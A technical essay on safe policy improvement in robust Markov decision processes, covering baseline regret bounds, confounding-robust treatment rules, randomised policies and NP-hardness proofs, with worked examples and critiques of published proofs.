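These bounds are very loose. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $R_{\max}=1$, they multiply the errors by 180. But every return lies between −10 and 10, so no policy can have a performance loss above 20. The error term is informative only if the error is below $20/180$, or about 0.11. In the earlier example with 36 states and 4 actions, getting every error below this level takes more than 5,300 samples of each state-action pair.

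In general the threshold is $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, whatever the size of the rewards, and it shrinks as the company puts more weight on the future. Petrik and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9999 in their battery problem, so the threshold there is about 0.0001.

They describe the bound for the nominal model as the weaker of the two because it uses the largest error anywhere. This is true when the errors are very uneven. Suppose the average error is 0.02 for the baseline and 0.05 for the best policy, and an untried action that neither policy uses has an error of 2. The bound for $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ is then 360, which is useless, and the error term for $\pi_S$ is 12.6. But if the error is 0.05 everywhere, the bound for $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ is 9, while the error term for $\pi_S$ is 18 because it counts the error once for each policy.

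The bound for $\pi_S$ always includes the second term in the minimum, which the bound for $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ lacks. This term limits the performance loss of $\pi_S$ to the baseline's loss, which is equivalent to safety. It is often the only term that matters. If the best policy mostly takes actions that are missing from the logs, $\bar e(\pi^\star)$ is close to 2 and the error term is far above 20.

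The accept-or-reject method has exactly the same bound as baseline regret. The proof shows why. Since $\pi_S$ has the largest guaranteed improvement of any policy, including $\pi^\star$, it follows that

$$\Phi(\pi_S)\ \le\ \Phi(\pi_B)-\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl(\rho(\pi^\star,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\bigr).$$

This step still compares both policies in the same model. The next step replaces the minimum with the worst return of $\pi^\star$ minus the best return of $\pi_B$, and these two returns can come from different models, as they can in the accept-or-reject test.

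In the two-state problem, the baseline's performance loss is 1 and the guaranteed improvement of the best policy is also 1, so the inequality above limits the loss of $\pi_S$ to 0. After the replacement, the limit becomes $1-(-9-10)=20$. Safety lowers the limit to 1 for both methods. Minimising baseline regret gives the best policy and a loss of 0, while the accept-or-reject method keeps the baseline and loses 1. Increasing the certain gain in the first state, and the unknown outcome in the second correspondingly, can make this difference arbitrarily large.

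## Where the objective changes the policy and where it keeps the baseline

Petrik and colleagues say their objective improves the baseline policy in states where the model is accurate and keeps the baseline everywhere else. This is nearly right, but it doesn't hold in every case. A policy can sometimes guarantee an improvement in a state where the model is inaccurate, and a perfect model of an action may not be enough to justify taking it.

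### One decision between two actions

The claim is easiest to test when there is only one decision. Suppose a hospital decides whether to treat each patient, and treating one patient has no effect on the next. For patients with recorded characteristics $x$, let $\tau(x)$ be the average outcome with treatment minus the average outcome without it, where higher outcomes are better. From the data, we know only that $\tau(x)$ lies between $\tau^-(x)$ and $\tau^+(x)$. The baseline policy treats these patients with probability $\pi_B(x)$.

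*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* proves that the following policy has the largest guaranteed improvement:

$$\pi(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau^-(x)\ge 0,\\ \pi_B(x) & \text{if } \tau^-(x)<0<\tau^+(x),\\ 0 & \text{if } \tau^+(x)\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The hospital treats if treatment cannot hurt on average, withholds treatment if it cannot help on average, and keeps the baseline if zero is inside the interval $[\tau^-(x), \tau^+(x)]$. Raising the probability of treatment by $d$ changes the average outcome by $d\,\tau(x)$, which is $d\,\tau^-(x)$ in the worst case. Lowering the probability by $d$ changes the average outcome by $-d\,\tau^+(x)$ in the worst case. When zero is inside the interval, both worst-case changes are negative, so any move away from the baseline could do harm.

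For example, suppose the interval for the treatment effect runs from −1 to 3 and the baseline treats half of these patients. Treating 70 per cent could lower the average outcome by 0.2, and treating 30 per cent could lower it by 0.6. The hospital therefore goes on treating half, even though the middle of the interval is 1. If it minimised regret against the optimum instead, it would treat 75 per cent whatever the baseline was, because that share makes the regret equal (0.75) at both ends of the interval.

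The rule depends on whether the data determine the sign of the difference, not on how precisely they estimate its size. If the interval runs from 1 to 9, the hospital should treat, because even a interval that wide is entirely positive. The hospital keeps the baseline when the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.02, since this much narrower interval includes zero.

The hospital can apply the rule to each group of patients separately because the uncertainty set allows the worst effect in every group at once and the hospital may treat any combination of groups. Restricting those combinations can change which groups it treats. Suppose the baseline treats nobody and the hospital will only use a policy that treats two equally large groups alike. If the intervals are 2 to 4 for one group and −1 to 1 for the other, treating both guarantees an average gain of at least 0.5, so the hospital would treat the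 second group even though its interval contains zero.

### When more data does not narrow the interval

Confounding, as in the live chat example, can bias an estimate no matter how many records there are. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) applies baseline regret to this problem. One of its motivating cases is hormone replacement therapy, which an observational study suggested reduced coronary heart disease by 40 to 50 per cent. In a parallel randomised trial, researchers had to stop the treatment early because heart disease had become dangerously frequent among the women receiving it. Prescriptions later fell by 80 per cent.

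A common way to evaluate a new treatment rule with old records is to weight each patient's outcome by one over the probability of the treatment they received. If doctors treated 20 per cent of a group, each treated patient counts five times, representing themselves and four untreated patients. But if the doctors acted on something they did not record, a particular patient's true probability of treatment may not have been 20 per cent, so five may be the wrong weight.

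Kallus and Zhou limit this error with a sensitivity parameter, written $\Lambda$ here, which is the largest factor by which unrecorded information could have multiplied or divided the odds of treatment. $\Lambda=1$ means no hidden confounding. A 20 per cent chance of treatment means odds of 1 to 4, so with $\Lambda=2$ the true odds could be anywhere from 1 to 8 up to 1 to 2, and the weight anywhere from 3 to 9. The hospital evaluates each new policy using the weights in these ranges that make it look worst relative to the baseline, then picks the policy that does best in that worst case. The hospital has to choose $\Lambda$ because the right value cannot be estimated from the records, and adding more patients would not narrow the ranges.

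Kallus and Zhou tested the method on partly simulated data built from the hormone study and the trial. They learned policies from the observational records and evaluated them on the randomised ones. Policies learned without allowing for confounding caused harm, while their method could improve on the baseline for a variety of possible treatment effects.

Kallus and Zhou's method also keeps the baseline more often than it needs to. If the weights are right, the weighted treated patients should add up to the whole population. Kallus and Zhou impose this condition only on the population as a whole, whereas *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* imposes it on every group of patients with the same recorded characteristics. The stricter condition rules out more weights, so this sharper method has a milder worst case. In a simulation with 2,000 people and a true $\Lambda$ of about 4.5, a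 method that ignored confounding treated 95 per cent of them. As the assumed $\Lambda$ rose, the share treated fell abruptly under Kallus and Zhou's method and gradually under the sharper one. Even the sharper method had its best average outcome at an assumed $\Lambda$ of about 2.7, because at the true value it kept the baseline too often.

The paper then applies the method to a US study of job training for disadvantaged adults, with 9,223 applicants. The study assigned eligibility at random, but about 23 per cent of applicants did not follow their assignment, so unrecorded factors such as motivation may have influenced who took part. The baseline is to train nobody. With $\Lambda=1$, the method assigns nearly everyone to training, but from $\Lambda=1.5$ upwards it assigns almost nobody, because the interval for the effect of training extends below zero for nearly every applicant. A calibration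 based on the random assignment gives $\Lambda=2.5$.

In an extension, the planner can also let applicants choose for themselves, as they did in the study. The data show average earnings under this arrangement directly, so maximising worst-case earnings is the same as maximising the guaranteed improvement over it. At $\Lambda=1.5$, the policy lets 98.5 per cent of applicants choose. So with the same data and the same allowance for confounding, the planner keeps the baseline for almost everyone, whether the baseline is training nobody or letting applicants choose. A rule that minimises regret against the optimum, with bounds derived from the random assignment, would train about 96 per cent.

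### A better estimator, or a different objective?

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* also aims to improve on Kallus and Zhou's method. It calculates the worst case from a formula instead of searching over weights. The paper proves that its estimator is statistically efficient, roughly meaning that no other unbiased estimator varies less from sample to sample. The table shows regret against a policy that treats at random, averaged over ten runs on simulated data. More negative numbers are better. Both robust methods used the true $\Lambda$.

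| True $\Lambda$ | Standard weighting, ignoring confounding | Kallus and Zhou | New estimator |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | −1.31 | −1.21 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.60 | −0.70 | −1.00 |
| 8 | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.66 |
| 16 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.30 |

The new estimator did worst when confounding was weak and best when it was strong. At $\Lambda=8$, its improvement was three times that of Kallus and Zhou's method. The result at $\Lambda=16$ is less certain because its reported spread is 0.22.

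We cannot tell from these numbers how much of the gain comes from better estimation, because the two methods also have different objectives. Kallus and Zhou minimise the worst-case regret against the random policy, and their policy moves back towards that baseline as $\Lambda$ grows. The new method optimises the worst-case outcome itself, without a baseline. Having no baseline helped in this simulation, but it also means the method lacks the safety guarantee.

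The paper includes a version for improving on a baseline and describes the two objectives as equivalent. They are equivalent if the baseline's value is known exactly, but not in general. Like the accept-or-reject test, the paper's bound for this version compares the new policy's worst value with the baseline's best value, even for patients whom both policies treat identically, so it can miss a guaranteed gain.

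### How the objective falls back in a sequence of decisions

When decisions follow one another, a change in one state also affects which states come later. An equation called the performance-difference identity keeps track of this. For any model $\xi$,

$$\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_x d_{\pi,\xi}(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,A_\xi(x,a).$$

Here $d_{\pi,\xi}(x)$ is the occupancy of state $x$ under the new policy. The advantage of action $a$ over the baseline, $A_\xi(x,a)$, is the return from taking $a$ once in state $x$ and then following the baseline, minus the return from following the baseline from $x$ onward.

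We can see why the identity holds by supposing that the company follows the new policy for $t$ steps and the baseline from then on. With $t=0$ this is the baseline, and as $t$ grows it approaches the new policy. Following the new policy for one more step changes only the choice of action at step $t$, so the return changes by $\gamma^t$ times the average advantage in the state reached. Adding up these changes over all steps gives the total difference in return between the two policies.

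We can check this result with the website example from the first section. Suppose the company replaces an offer that 5 per cent of visitors accept with one that 6 per cent accept. Showing the new offer once raises the chance of a purchase by 0.01. A purchase is worth 100 and arrives one step later, so the advantage is $0.9\times0.01\times100=0.9$. The occupancy of the arrival state is 0.526. Multiplying the two and dividing by $1-\gamma=0.1$ gives a gain of 4.74, which matches the earlier formula, $474q$.

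If the new policy chooses actions with the same probabilities as the baseline in some state, the average advantage there is zero in every model in $\Xi$, however inaccurate $\hat P$ may be in that state. The company can therefore copy the baseline in a state to make that state's term in the sum zero, whichever model nature chooses. This lets the objective fall back to the baseline without anyone marking states as reliable or unreliable.

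The identity also extends part of the one-step rule to sequences. If every change the new policy makes has an advantage of at least zero in every model, the total cannot be negative, because occupancies are never negative. But an action's advantage depends on everything that happens afterwards, so an accurate model of a single state is neither necessary nor sufficient for a guaranteed improvement there.

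### Large gains and large errors

Suppose the baseline action is worth exactly 4 and an alternative is worth between 6 and 10. The alternative's value is very uncertain, but switching to it gains at least 2.

Such an interval could come from an action that yields 20 with an estimated probability of 0.4 and nothing otherwise. An ℓ1 error of 0.2 lets the true probability range from 0.3 to 0.5, so the action's value ranges from 6 to 10. The company could justify the switch with any ℓ1 error below 0.4. For one action with two outcomes, the count-based bound falls below 0.4 after 47 observations.

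Suppose the estimated probability is 0.25, so the alternative has an estimated value of 5. The company can switch only when the error is below 0.1, which takes about 740 observations. The estimated gain is a quarter as large, so the company needs 16 times as much data. The smaller an action's advantage over the baseline, the more accurate the model must be before the company can switch to it.

Petrik and colleagues say in their introduction that the learned policy should apply either where the improvement is significant or where the model error is small. Their shorter summary leaves out the size of the improvement.

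### Uncertainty that both policies share

In the earlier two-state problem, both policies always moved on to the uncertain state, so its value cancelled completely. If one policy visits an uncertain state more often than the other, only part of the uncertainty cancels.

Suppose a company can redesign a page on its website. The new design earns 0.5 more immediately, but it also changes how many visitors go on to a subscription page. That page is worth between −10 and 10 after discounting, because nobody knows whether subscribers stay long enough to cover the cost of attracting them. Visitors who do not go there are worth 0 from then on. If the new design changes the probability of reaching the subscription page by $d$, and the page is worth $v$, the gain is

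$$0.5+d\,v\ \ge\ 0.5-10\,|d|.$$

The company is sure not to lose only if the two visit probabilities differ by at most 0.05. If the baseline sends 50 per cent of visitors to the subscription page and the new design sends 52 per cent, the gain is at least 0.3. If the new design sends 60 per cent, the company could lose 0.5. It could also lose 0.5 if the new design sends only 40 per cent, because the page might be worth 10 and fewer visitors would reach it.

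The company has to reject the 60 per cent design even if it has a perfect model of the page it wants to redesign, with both visit probabilities known exactly. This is because it is uncertain how much the subscription page is worth. To accept the design, it would need evidence that the subscription page is worth at least −5. Showing the design to only some visitors would not help, because this shrinks the immediate gain and the possible loss by the same proportion.

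The problem is greatest when an action leads to a state that the baseline never visits. Suppose the company adds a button that earns 1 immediately and always takes visitors to a new page. The error function for the button is zero, but the new page is worth between −10 and 10, while the existing route is worth 0 from that point on. The button's gain is therefore between −9 and 11, so the company has to leave it out.

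The company has to fall back to the baseline at a point where its model is accurate, before visitors reach the new page. Copying the baseline only on the new page would set that page's term in the identity to zero, but the page's uncertain value would still be part of the button's advantage.

### Gains that only a randomised policy can guarantee

Petrik and colleagues also give an example in which the company can guarantee a gain only by randomising. The company first chooses between a safe option worth 2 and a risky one. With an unknown probability $p$ between 0 and 1, the risky option leads to a second choice, between rewards of 2 and 3. Otherwise it gives a reward of 1. There is no discounting. The baseline takes the risky option and, if it reaches the second choice, takes the 2. Its return is $2p+(1-p)=1+p$.

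There are two obvious ways to improve on this:

- Keep the risky option, but take the 3 when the later choice comes up. This gains $p$, which is zero if the choice never comes up.
- Take the safe option. This gains $2-(1+p)=1-p$, which is zero if the baseline always gets its 2.

Neither change can do harm, but neither guarantees any gain. No deterministic policy does, because taking the safe option means that the later choice never arises. Now suppose the company flips a fair coin between the safe and risky options, and takes the 3 whenever it can. Its return is

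$$\tfrac12\times 2+\tfrac12\,(1+2p)=1.5+p,$$

which is exactly 0.5 more than the baseline's return for every value of $p$. The company gets half of each improvement, and one is large whenever the other is small.

The same approach can use an action that would be unsafe on its own. If the safe option is worth 1.5 instead of 2, choosing it gains $0.5-p$, which can range from −0.5 to 0.5. The one-step rule would keep the baseline because this interval contains zero. The coin flip still guarantees a gain of 0.25, but only on average. If $p=1$, the company earns 1.5 half the time, when the baseline would have earned 2.

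Petrik and colleagues use the original example to prove that the loss from considering only deterministic policies "cannot be bounded", meaning that there is no constant $c$ for which the best randomised guarantee is always at most $c$ times the best deterministic one. In the example, the best randomised guarantee is 0.5 and the best deterministic one is 0, and no multiple of 0 reaches 0.5. A reviewer asked why the theorem uses a ratio, since a bound on the difference would not lead to the same conclusion.

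The ratio makes the loss sound larger than it is. The company gives up a gain of 0.5, which is substantial on a baseline return of between 1 and 2. If it could also make a separate change with a certain gain of 0.1, the guarantees would be 0.6 and 0.1. The ratio would then be 6, but the difference would still be 0.5. Larger rewards increase the difference, but with a fixed $R_{\max}$ and a discount factor below 1, it cannot exceed $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The theorem does establish that a search over deterministic policies can fail to find a guaranteed gain when one exists.

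### What has to be accurate

In the coin-flip example, the company may know nothing about $p$. The return of each policy could then lie anywhere in a range of width 1, but the difference between the two returns is exactly 0.5. In the button example, by contrast, the company has a perfect model of what the button does but cannot tell whether adding it would be an improvement.

The company can therefore improve on the baseline even where its model is inaccurate, as long as it knows the difference in return between the new policy and the baseline accurately enough to be sure that it is positive. Data about the subscription page are worth collecting if a redesign would change how many visitors reach it. If the redesign changes neither that number nor how those visitors are treated, the company can go ahead without learning more about the page.

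## Why the exact problem is computationally hard

To maximise the guaranteed improvement, a company has to find the model in $\Xi$ under which a policy performs worst relative to the baseline, and then find the policy for which that worst case is best. Petrik and colleagues state that both steps are NP-hard. Their published proof has gaps, but a different proof from 2026 confirms most of the result.

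NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The standard example is satisfiability, the question of whether a formula's true-or-false variables can be set so that the whole formula is true. Checking one setting is easy, but 50 variables have about $10^{15}$ settings. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every question in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, so a particular company's problem may still be easy.

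### Why a worst-case return is easy to compute

Suppose first that there is no baseline and the company only wants the worst-case return of a policy $\pi$. With a rectangular set, the worst-case return $v(x)$ from each state satisfies

$$v(x)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\Bigl[r(x,a)+\gamma\min_{p}\sum_y p(y)\,v(y)\Bigr],$$

where the minimum is over distributions $p$ within ℓ1 distance $e(x,a)$ of the nominal one. To find it, nature moves probability $e(x,a)/2$ from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one.

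For example, suppose a page leads to three others that are worth 10, 6 and 1, with estimated probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The estimated value of the next page is 6.2. If $e=0.4$, nature moves 0.2 of the probability from the best page to the worst, and the value falls to 4.4. A computer can start from a rough guess of $v$ and repeat this calculation for every state until the values converge, because each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$.

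This works because lowering the value of one page can only lower the values of the pages that lead to it. Nature therefore faces no trade-off between states, and the worst choice in each state is part of the worst choice overall.

### One model for two policies

The worst case in a comparison with the baseline is one where the new policy's return is low and the baseline's is high. Wherever both policies take the same uncertain action, the same transition probabilities affect both returns.

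Suppose both policies show the same offer on a page where a purchase is worth 10. The baseline brings 40 per cent of visitors to the page. The new policy brings either 20 or 60 per cent, depending on an uncertain transition earlier in the site. If it brings 60 per cent, purchases there help the new policy more than the baseline, so nature makes them rare. If it brings 20 per cent, they help the baseline more, so nature makes them common.

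Nature's best choice on the page therefore depends on its choices earlier in the site. The state-by-state calculation works from later states to earlier ones and does not track how often each policy reaches the page. With many such pages, nature may have to consider its choices in combination, and each page with two alternatives doubles the number of combinations.

### Turning a formula into a planning problem

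Petrik and colleagues prove hardness by a reduction, which is a quick way of translating any formula into a planning problem whose answer reveals whether the formula is satisfiable. They illustrate it with

$$(a\lor b\lor\lnot c)\ \land\ (\lnot a\lor d\lor b).$$

The symbols $\lor$, $\land$ and $\lnot$ mean "or", "and" and "not". Each bracket is a clause, and each entry in a clause is a literal. The formula is true if every clause contains at least one true literal, which happens in 12 of the 16 possible settings.

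Each variable gets a state in which nature chooses true or false. Each literal gets two states, in which nature chooses 1 or 0. Choosing 1 in the first and 0 in the second makes the variable true in that literal, and the reverse makes it false. Nature can thus give $a$ one value in the first clause and another in the second, so something has to penalise it for being inconsistent. (A literal needs two states because the next step depends only on the current state. A check that began with "$a$ is true" must therefore run through different states from one that began with "$a$ is false".)

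The two policies produce two different processes on these states:

- **The new policy** goes through the clauses in order. It receives −1 if nature has made at least one literal true in every clause, and 0 otherwise.
- **The baseline** goes through the variables. It receives 1 if every literal agrees with the value that nature chose for its variable, and 0 otherwise.

Nature minimizes the new policy's return minus the baseline's. This difference cannot be lower than −2, and it equals −2 only if every clause is true and every literal is consistent.

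| Nature's choices in the example | New policy | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $b$ true, the rest false, all literals consistent | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| $a$ and $b$ false, $c$ true, all literals consistent | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The same, but with $a$ true in the first clause only | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Nature can therefore reach −2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For example, it can make both clauses of the unsatisfiable formula $a\land\lnot a$ true only by being inconsistent about $a$.

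Both policies are fixed here, and the only unknown is the worst model. If the reduction is sound, even evaluating a given policy is NP-hard, so a company could not avoid the difficulty by guessing a good policy and then calculating its exact guarantee.

### Gaps in the printed proof

The written argument has several sign errors. It describes nature as maximising the difference in returns, when nature's problem is to minimise it. At one point it gives the new policy a return of 1 and the baseline a return of −1, which would make the difference 2. Correcting these errors does not change the argument.

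One reviewer of the paper by Petrik and colleagues found the proof hard to follow and asked why some literals were missing from one of the diagrams. They are probably missing because $c$ and $d$ each occur only once, so there are no other occurrences to compare them with through the baseline. The reviewer also pointed out that if the input listed every model in $\Xi$, finding the worst one would take time polynomial in the length of that list. The theorem therefore has to assume a compact description of $\Xi$. The ℓ1 set has one because $\hat P$ and $e$ determine it completely.

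A more serious problem appears when the proof turns the two processes into one robust MDP. It gives every state two actions. The new policy always takes $a_1$, which follows the clause process, and the baseline always takes $a_2$, which follows the consistency process. But $\Xi$ is rectangular, so nature can choose the transitions for $a_1$ and $a_2$ separately. The evaluation then splits into two easy problems:

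$$\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\bigr)=\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\rho(\pi,\xi)-\max_{\xi\in\Xi}\rho(\pi_B,\xi).$$

For the formula $a\land\lnot a$, nature can make both clauses true under $a_1$ and keep the literals consistent under $a_2$. Nature therefore reaches the lowest value even though the formula is unsatisfiable, so we can no longer use the answer to determine satisfiability.

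Letting both policies take the same action doesn't fix this on its own, because the same action from the same state leads to the same next states, and the two processes need to reach different ones. The reduction for evaluating a policy does work if the uncertainty set links the transition probabilities of the two actions in a state, as the looser kind of rectangularity allows, but the theorem uses a different uncertainty set.

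The last construction also subtracts 3 from the baseline's return for each step, to discourage the new policy from copying it. The baseline stops as soon as it finds an inconsistent literal, so nature can spare it most of this penalty by failing the first check. In the two-clause example, passing all the checks takes six steps and gives the baseline $1-18=-17$, while failing the first one gives it −6. Nature prefers −6, which defeats the purpose of the check.

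These two objections come from working through the printed construction, not from a published correction. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* does say in a footnote that the 2016 proof holds only under a restrictive constraint on the policies. It doesn't specify the constraint, but it gives a proof without such a constraint.

### A proof that works

In the 2026 proof, both policies take the same uncertain action for each literal, so nature has to make one choice for both. They arrive at a state that records the outcome, then take different actions whose effects are known exactly, so they can still reach different states afterwards.

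One policy goes through the clauses, and the other picks a variable uniformly at random and checks whether its literals are consistent. Extra waiting states make every path equally long, so stopping early has no effect on discounting. With the clause policy as the baseline, the worst-case baseline regret is 2 when the formula is satisfiable and at most $2-1/n$ when it is not, where $n$ is the number of variables.

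Allowing nature to choose any probability between 0 and 1 for each literal, rather than only 0 or 1, does not help it. Neither policy takes the same uncertain action twice, so the difference in returns is linear in each probability when the others are held fixed, and a linear function on an interval is largest at one of the endpoints.

The theorem shows that deciding whether worst-case regret stays below a given limit is coNP-hard. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. In problems like this one, a single bad model is enough to show that a policy breaks the limit, but a company that wants a guarantee has the harder task of showing that no such model exists.

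This covers the comparison of two given policies. The paper's hardness result for finding the best policy, mentioned earlier, concerns regret against the optimal policy in each model. That result also holds for rectangular sets, so switching to that kind of regret would not make the problem easier. The following sketch, which is not from either paper, extends the result on comparing policies to finding the best policy against a fixed baseline. It ignores discounting and adds a penalty of 3 to each known action that only the baseline is meant to take. A new policy that copies one of these actions loses at least 3, but its final payoff can improve by at most 2, from −1 to 1. Copying therefore makes the policy worse in every model, and the best new policy is the one in the comparison. The penalties on the baseline's path must add up to the same total whatever nature does, which the waiting states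 can ensure.

In the 2026 proof, each uncertain action leads to one of two states, with any probability from 0 to 1. An ℓ1 bound of 1 around equal probabilities gives exactly this range if the company knows that no other next state is possible, which is a natural assumption for an offer that visitors can only accept or decline. Petrik and colleagues' definition of $\Xi$ doesn't rule out other next states, so nature could also move half of the probability to a third state and skip some of the checks. The 2026 proof therefore establishes hardness for ℓ1 sets with known possible next states, but not for unrestricted ones.

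### When the worst model is not an extreme one

On a real website, visitors return to the same pages, and this makes the comparison harder in another way. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example with $\gamma=0.5$. An uncertain first step leads to a setback with probability $x$, and otherwise to a state worth 2. After a setback, the baseline goes back to the start and tries again, while the new policy gives up and earns nothing more. The returns are

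$$\rho(\pi_B,x)=\frac{1-x}{1-x/4},\qquad \rho(\pi,x)=1-x,$$

so the baseline regret is $x(1-x)/(4-x)$. It is zero at $x=0$, where setbacks never happen, and at $x=1$, where trying again never helps. In between it rises to a maximum of $7-4\sqrt3$, or about 0.072, at $x\approx0.54$. A company that checked only the two extremes would conclude that the new policy could never do worse than the baseline, when in fact it does worse in every model between them.

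The square root in the answer is also a problem. By combining many such loops, the paper turns the comparison of two policies into the question of whether a sum of square roots reaches a given whole number. The sum and the whole number can be so close that it is unclear how many digits a computer would need to compare them, and nobody has proved that a polynomial-time method exists.

### Lists of models and linked uncertainty

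If a company replaces $\Xi$ with a short list of models, it can easily evaluate a policy by computing both returns in each model and taking the smallest difference. But choosing the best policy can still be hard. In *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Li (2025) proves this for lists of only two models.

The proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a set of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8, and the policy chooses between two actions at each of three steps, one step per number. In the first model, the first action has a cost equal to that step's number and the second has a cost of zero. In the second model, these costs are swapped. The policy's costs in the two models always add up to 16, so its worst-case cost is at least 8. A deterministic policy achieves 8 only if it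 chooses one action at the step for 8 and the other action at the steps for 3 and 5, which splits the numbers into two groups with equal sums. Finding such a split is hard when there are hundreds of large numbers.

A policy that flips a fair coin at each step also has an expected cost of 8 in both models, without solving the puzzle. Li therefore gives a second construction in which randomising adds to the cost, so a policy can reach half the total only by splitting deterministically.

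Li's objective is worst-case cost, but the result also applies to baseline regret. We can add a first action with a known, very high cost in both models and have the baseline take it. The baseline's return is then the same in both models, so the policy with the lowest worst-case cost also has the largest guaranteed improvement.

Another of Li's examples shows why improving a policy in small steps can fail. One policy in the example has a worst-case cost of 0 and is better than every policy close to it, but a policy further away has a cost of −1. A search that moves only to better policies nearby would stop at 0.

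One reviewer asked Petrik and colleagues whether optimising two MDPs at once was already known to be hard. Related results exist for larger sets of MDPs. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that deciding whether one policy can reach a given average reward over a set of MDPs is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP), even when each MDP lasts only three steps. Guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven eighths of the best average reward is also NP-hard.

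*Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) studies the same kind of problem with a weight on each model. It points out that a state no longer has a single value when the model is unknown. Backward induction for ordinary MDPs relies on such values.

Even the ordinary worst-case return is hard to compute when the uncertainty is linked across states, as in the earlier price-sensitivity example. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) cites a proof that computing that return for a single policy is strongly NP-hard for general linked uncertainty sets with flat faces. "Strongly" means the problem stays hard even when all the numbers in the input are small.

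Grand-Clément examines uncertainty sets in which every transition distribution is a mixture of $r$ unknown distributions. The papers that introduced these sets claimed that evaluating a policy with them was tractable, but he proves that it is NP-hard even when $r=1$. A company with realistic, linked uncertainty therefore can't assume that worst-case return is easier to compute than baseline regret.

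### Cases that can be solved exactly

Comparing a new policy with the baseline is easy if the two never take the same uncertain action. The evaluation then splits into finding the new policy's worst return and the baseline's best return, as in the flawed 2016 construction. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes that both parts take polynomial time. For such a pair, comparing these two returns is no more cautious than using baseline regret.

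Evaluating a policy is also manageable if it shares only a few uncertain actions with the baseline and neither policy can return to them. The company can try every combination of extreme choices for those actions and solve the two easy problems each time. Ten shared actions with two extreme choices each give 1,024 combinations, whereas 50 give about $10^{15}$. The company would still have to search for the best policy.

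For larger problems, the 2026 paper shows how to write the comparison as a statement about polynomial equations. Algorithms can decide any such statement, but their running time can grow exponentially. The paper's experiments instead use an approximation that divides the uncertain parameters into cells. This took about 45 minutes on a data-centre cooling problem with 330 states and two unknown parameters.

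Petrik and colleagues identify a case in which the company can find the best policy exactly. Suppose $e(x,\pi_B(x))=0$ in every state $x$, so the company knows exactly what happens when it follows its deterministic baseline. The baseline's return is then the same number in every model, and subtracting it doesn't affect which policy is best:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\bigr)=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\rho(\pi,\xi).$$

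The right-hand side is an ordinary robust MDP, which the company can solve in polynomial time. Some deterministic policy is optimal in this case, so the company doesn't need to randomize. The accept-or-reject method gives an equally good guarantee, since the baseline's best and worst returns are equal. The July 2016 preprint by Petrik and colleagues has "arg min" over policies in the right-hand side, which would select the policy with the lowest worst-case return. The final version has "arg max".

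The argument holds whenever the baseline's return is constant, even if its transitions are unknown. For example, a company that currently leaves its battery unused earns nothing from trading, however prices move. It can therefore maximise its guaranteed improvement by solving an ordinary robust MDP.

The return of most baselines depends on uncertain transitions, and no finite log reduces the error in the transition estimates to exactly zero. The simplest approximate method still sets this error to zero.

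## Approximate methods for problems with a finite list of states

The simplest approximate method comes from the case that a company can solve exactly, in which it knows precisely what happens when it follows its baseline. Petrik and colleagues treat every problem as if it were like this. They replace the error function with

$$\tilde e(x,a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a=\pi_B(x),\\ e(x,a) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

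and maximise the guaranteed improvement over the smaller uncertainty set $\tilde\Xi$ that this error function defines. The baseline has the same return in every model in $\tilde\Xi$, so the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP.

### Why the baseline's errors might not matter

One of the two reasons Petrik and colleagues give for ignoring these errors is that the logs usually come from running the baseline, so they contain many samples of its actions. A reviewer of their paper said this works best when the company mostly follows the baseline but occasionally tries another action at random. The logs then cover the baseline well and still contain some evidence about the alternatives.

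The other reason is that an uncertain transition often affects both policies in the same way, so it has little effect on the difference between their returns. In the earlier two-state problem, which is the ideal case, the algorithm finds the policy with the guaranteed gain of 1.

Suppose neither reason applies. The baseline's action returns 10 with an estimated probability of one half and 0 otherwise, but the company has so few samples that the true probability could be anything from 0 to 1. An alternative action always returns 6.

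| | Baseline | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nominal model | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Best case for the baseline | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Worst case for the baseline | 0 | 6 | 6 |

When the baseline's error is set to zero, its return is 5 in every model the algorithm considers. The algorithm therefore reports a guaranteed improvement of 1, and the company switches. In the true model, the company may lose 4. Optimizing the exact objective keeps the baseline, because switching with even a small probability $\lambda$ could lose $4\lambda$.

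More data on the baseline would remove the problem. If the estimate stayed at one half, the exact objective would also favour the switch once the ℓ1 error fell to 0.2, which takes about 185 samples with the two-outcome bound. A company with 10,000 records of this action could safely ignore the error in this example.

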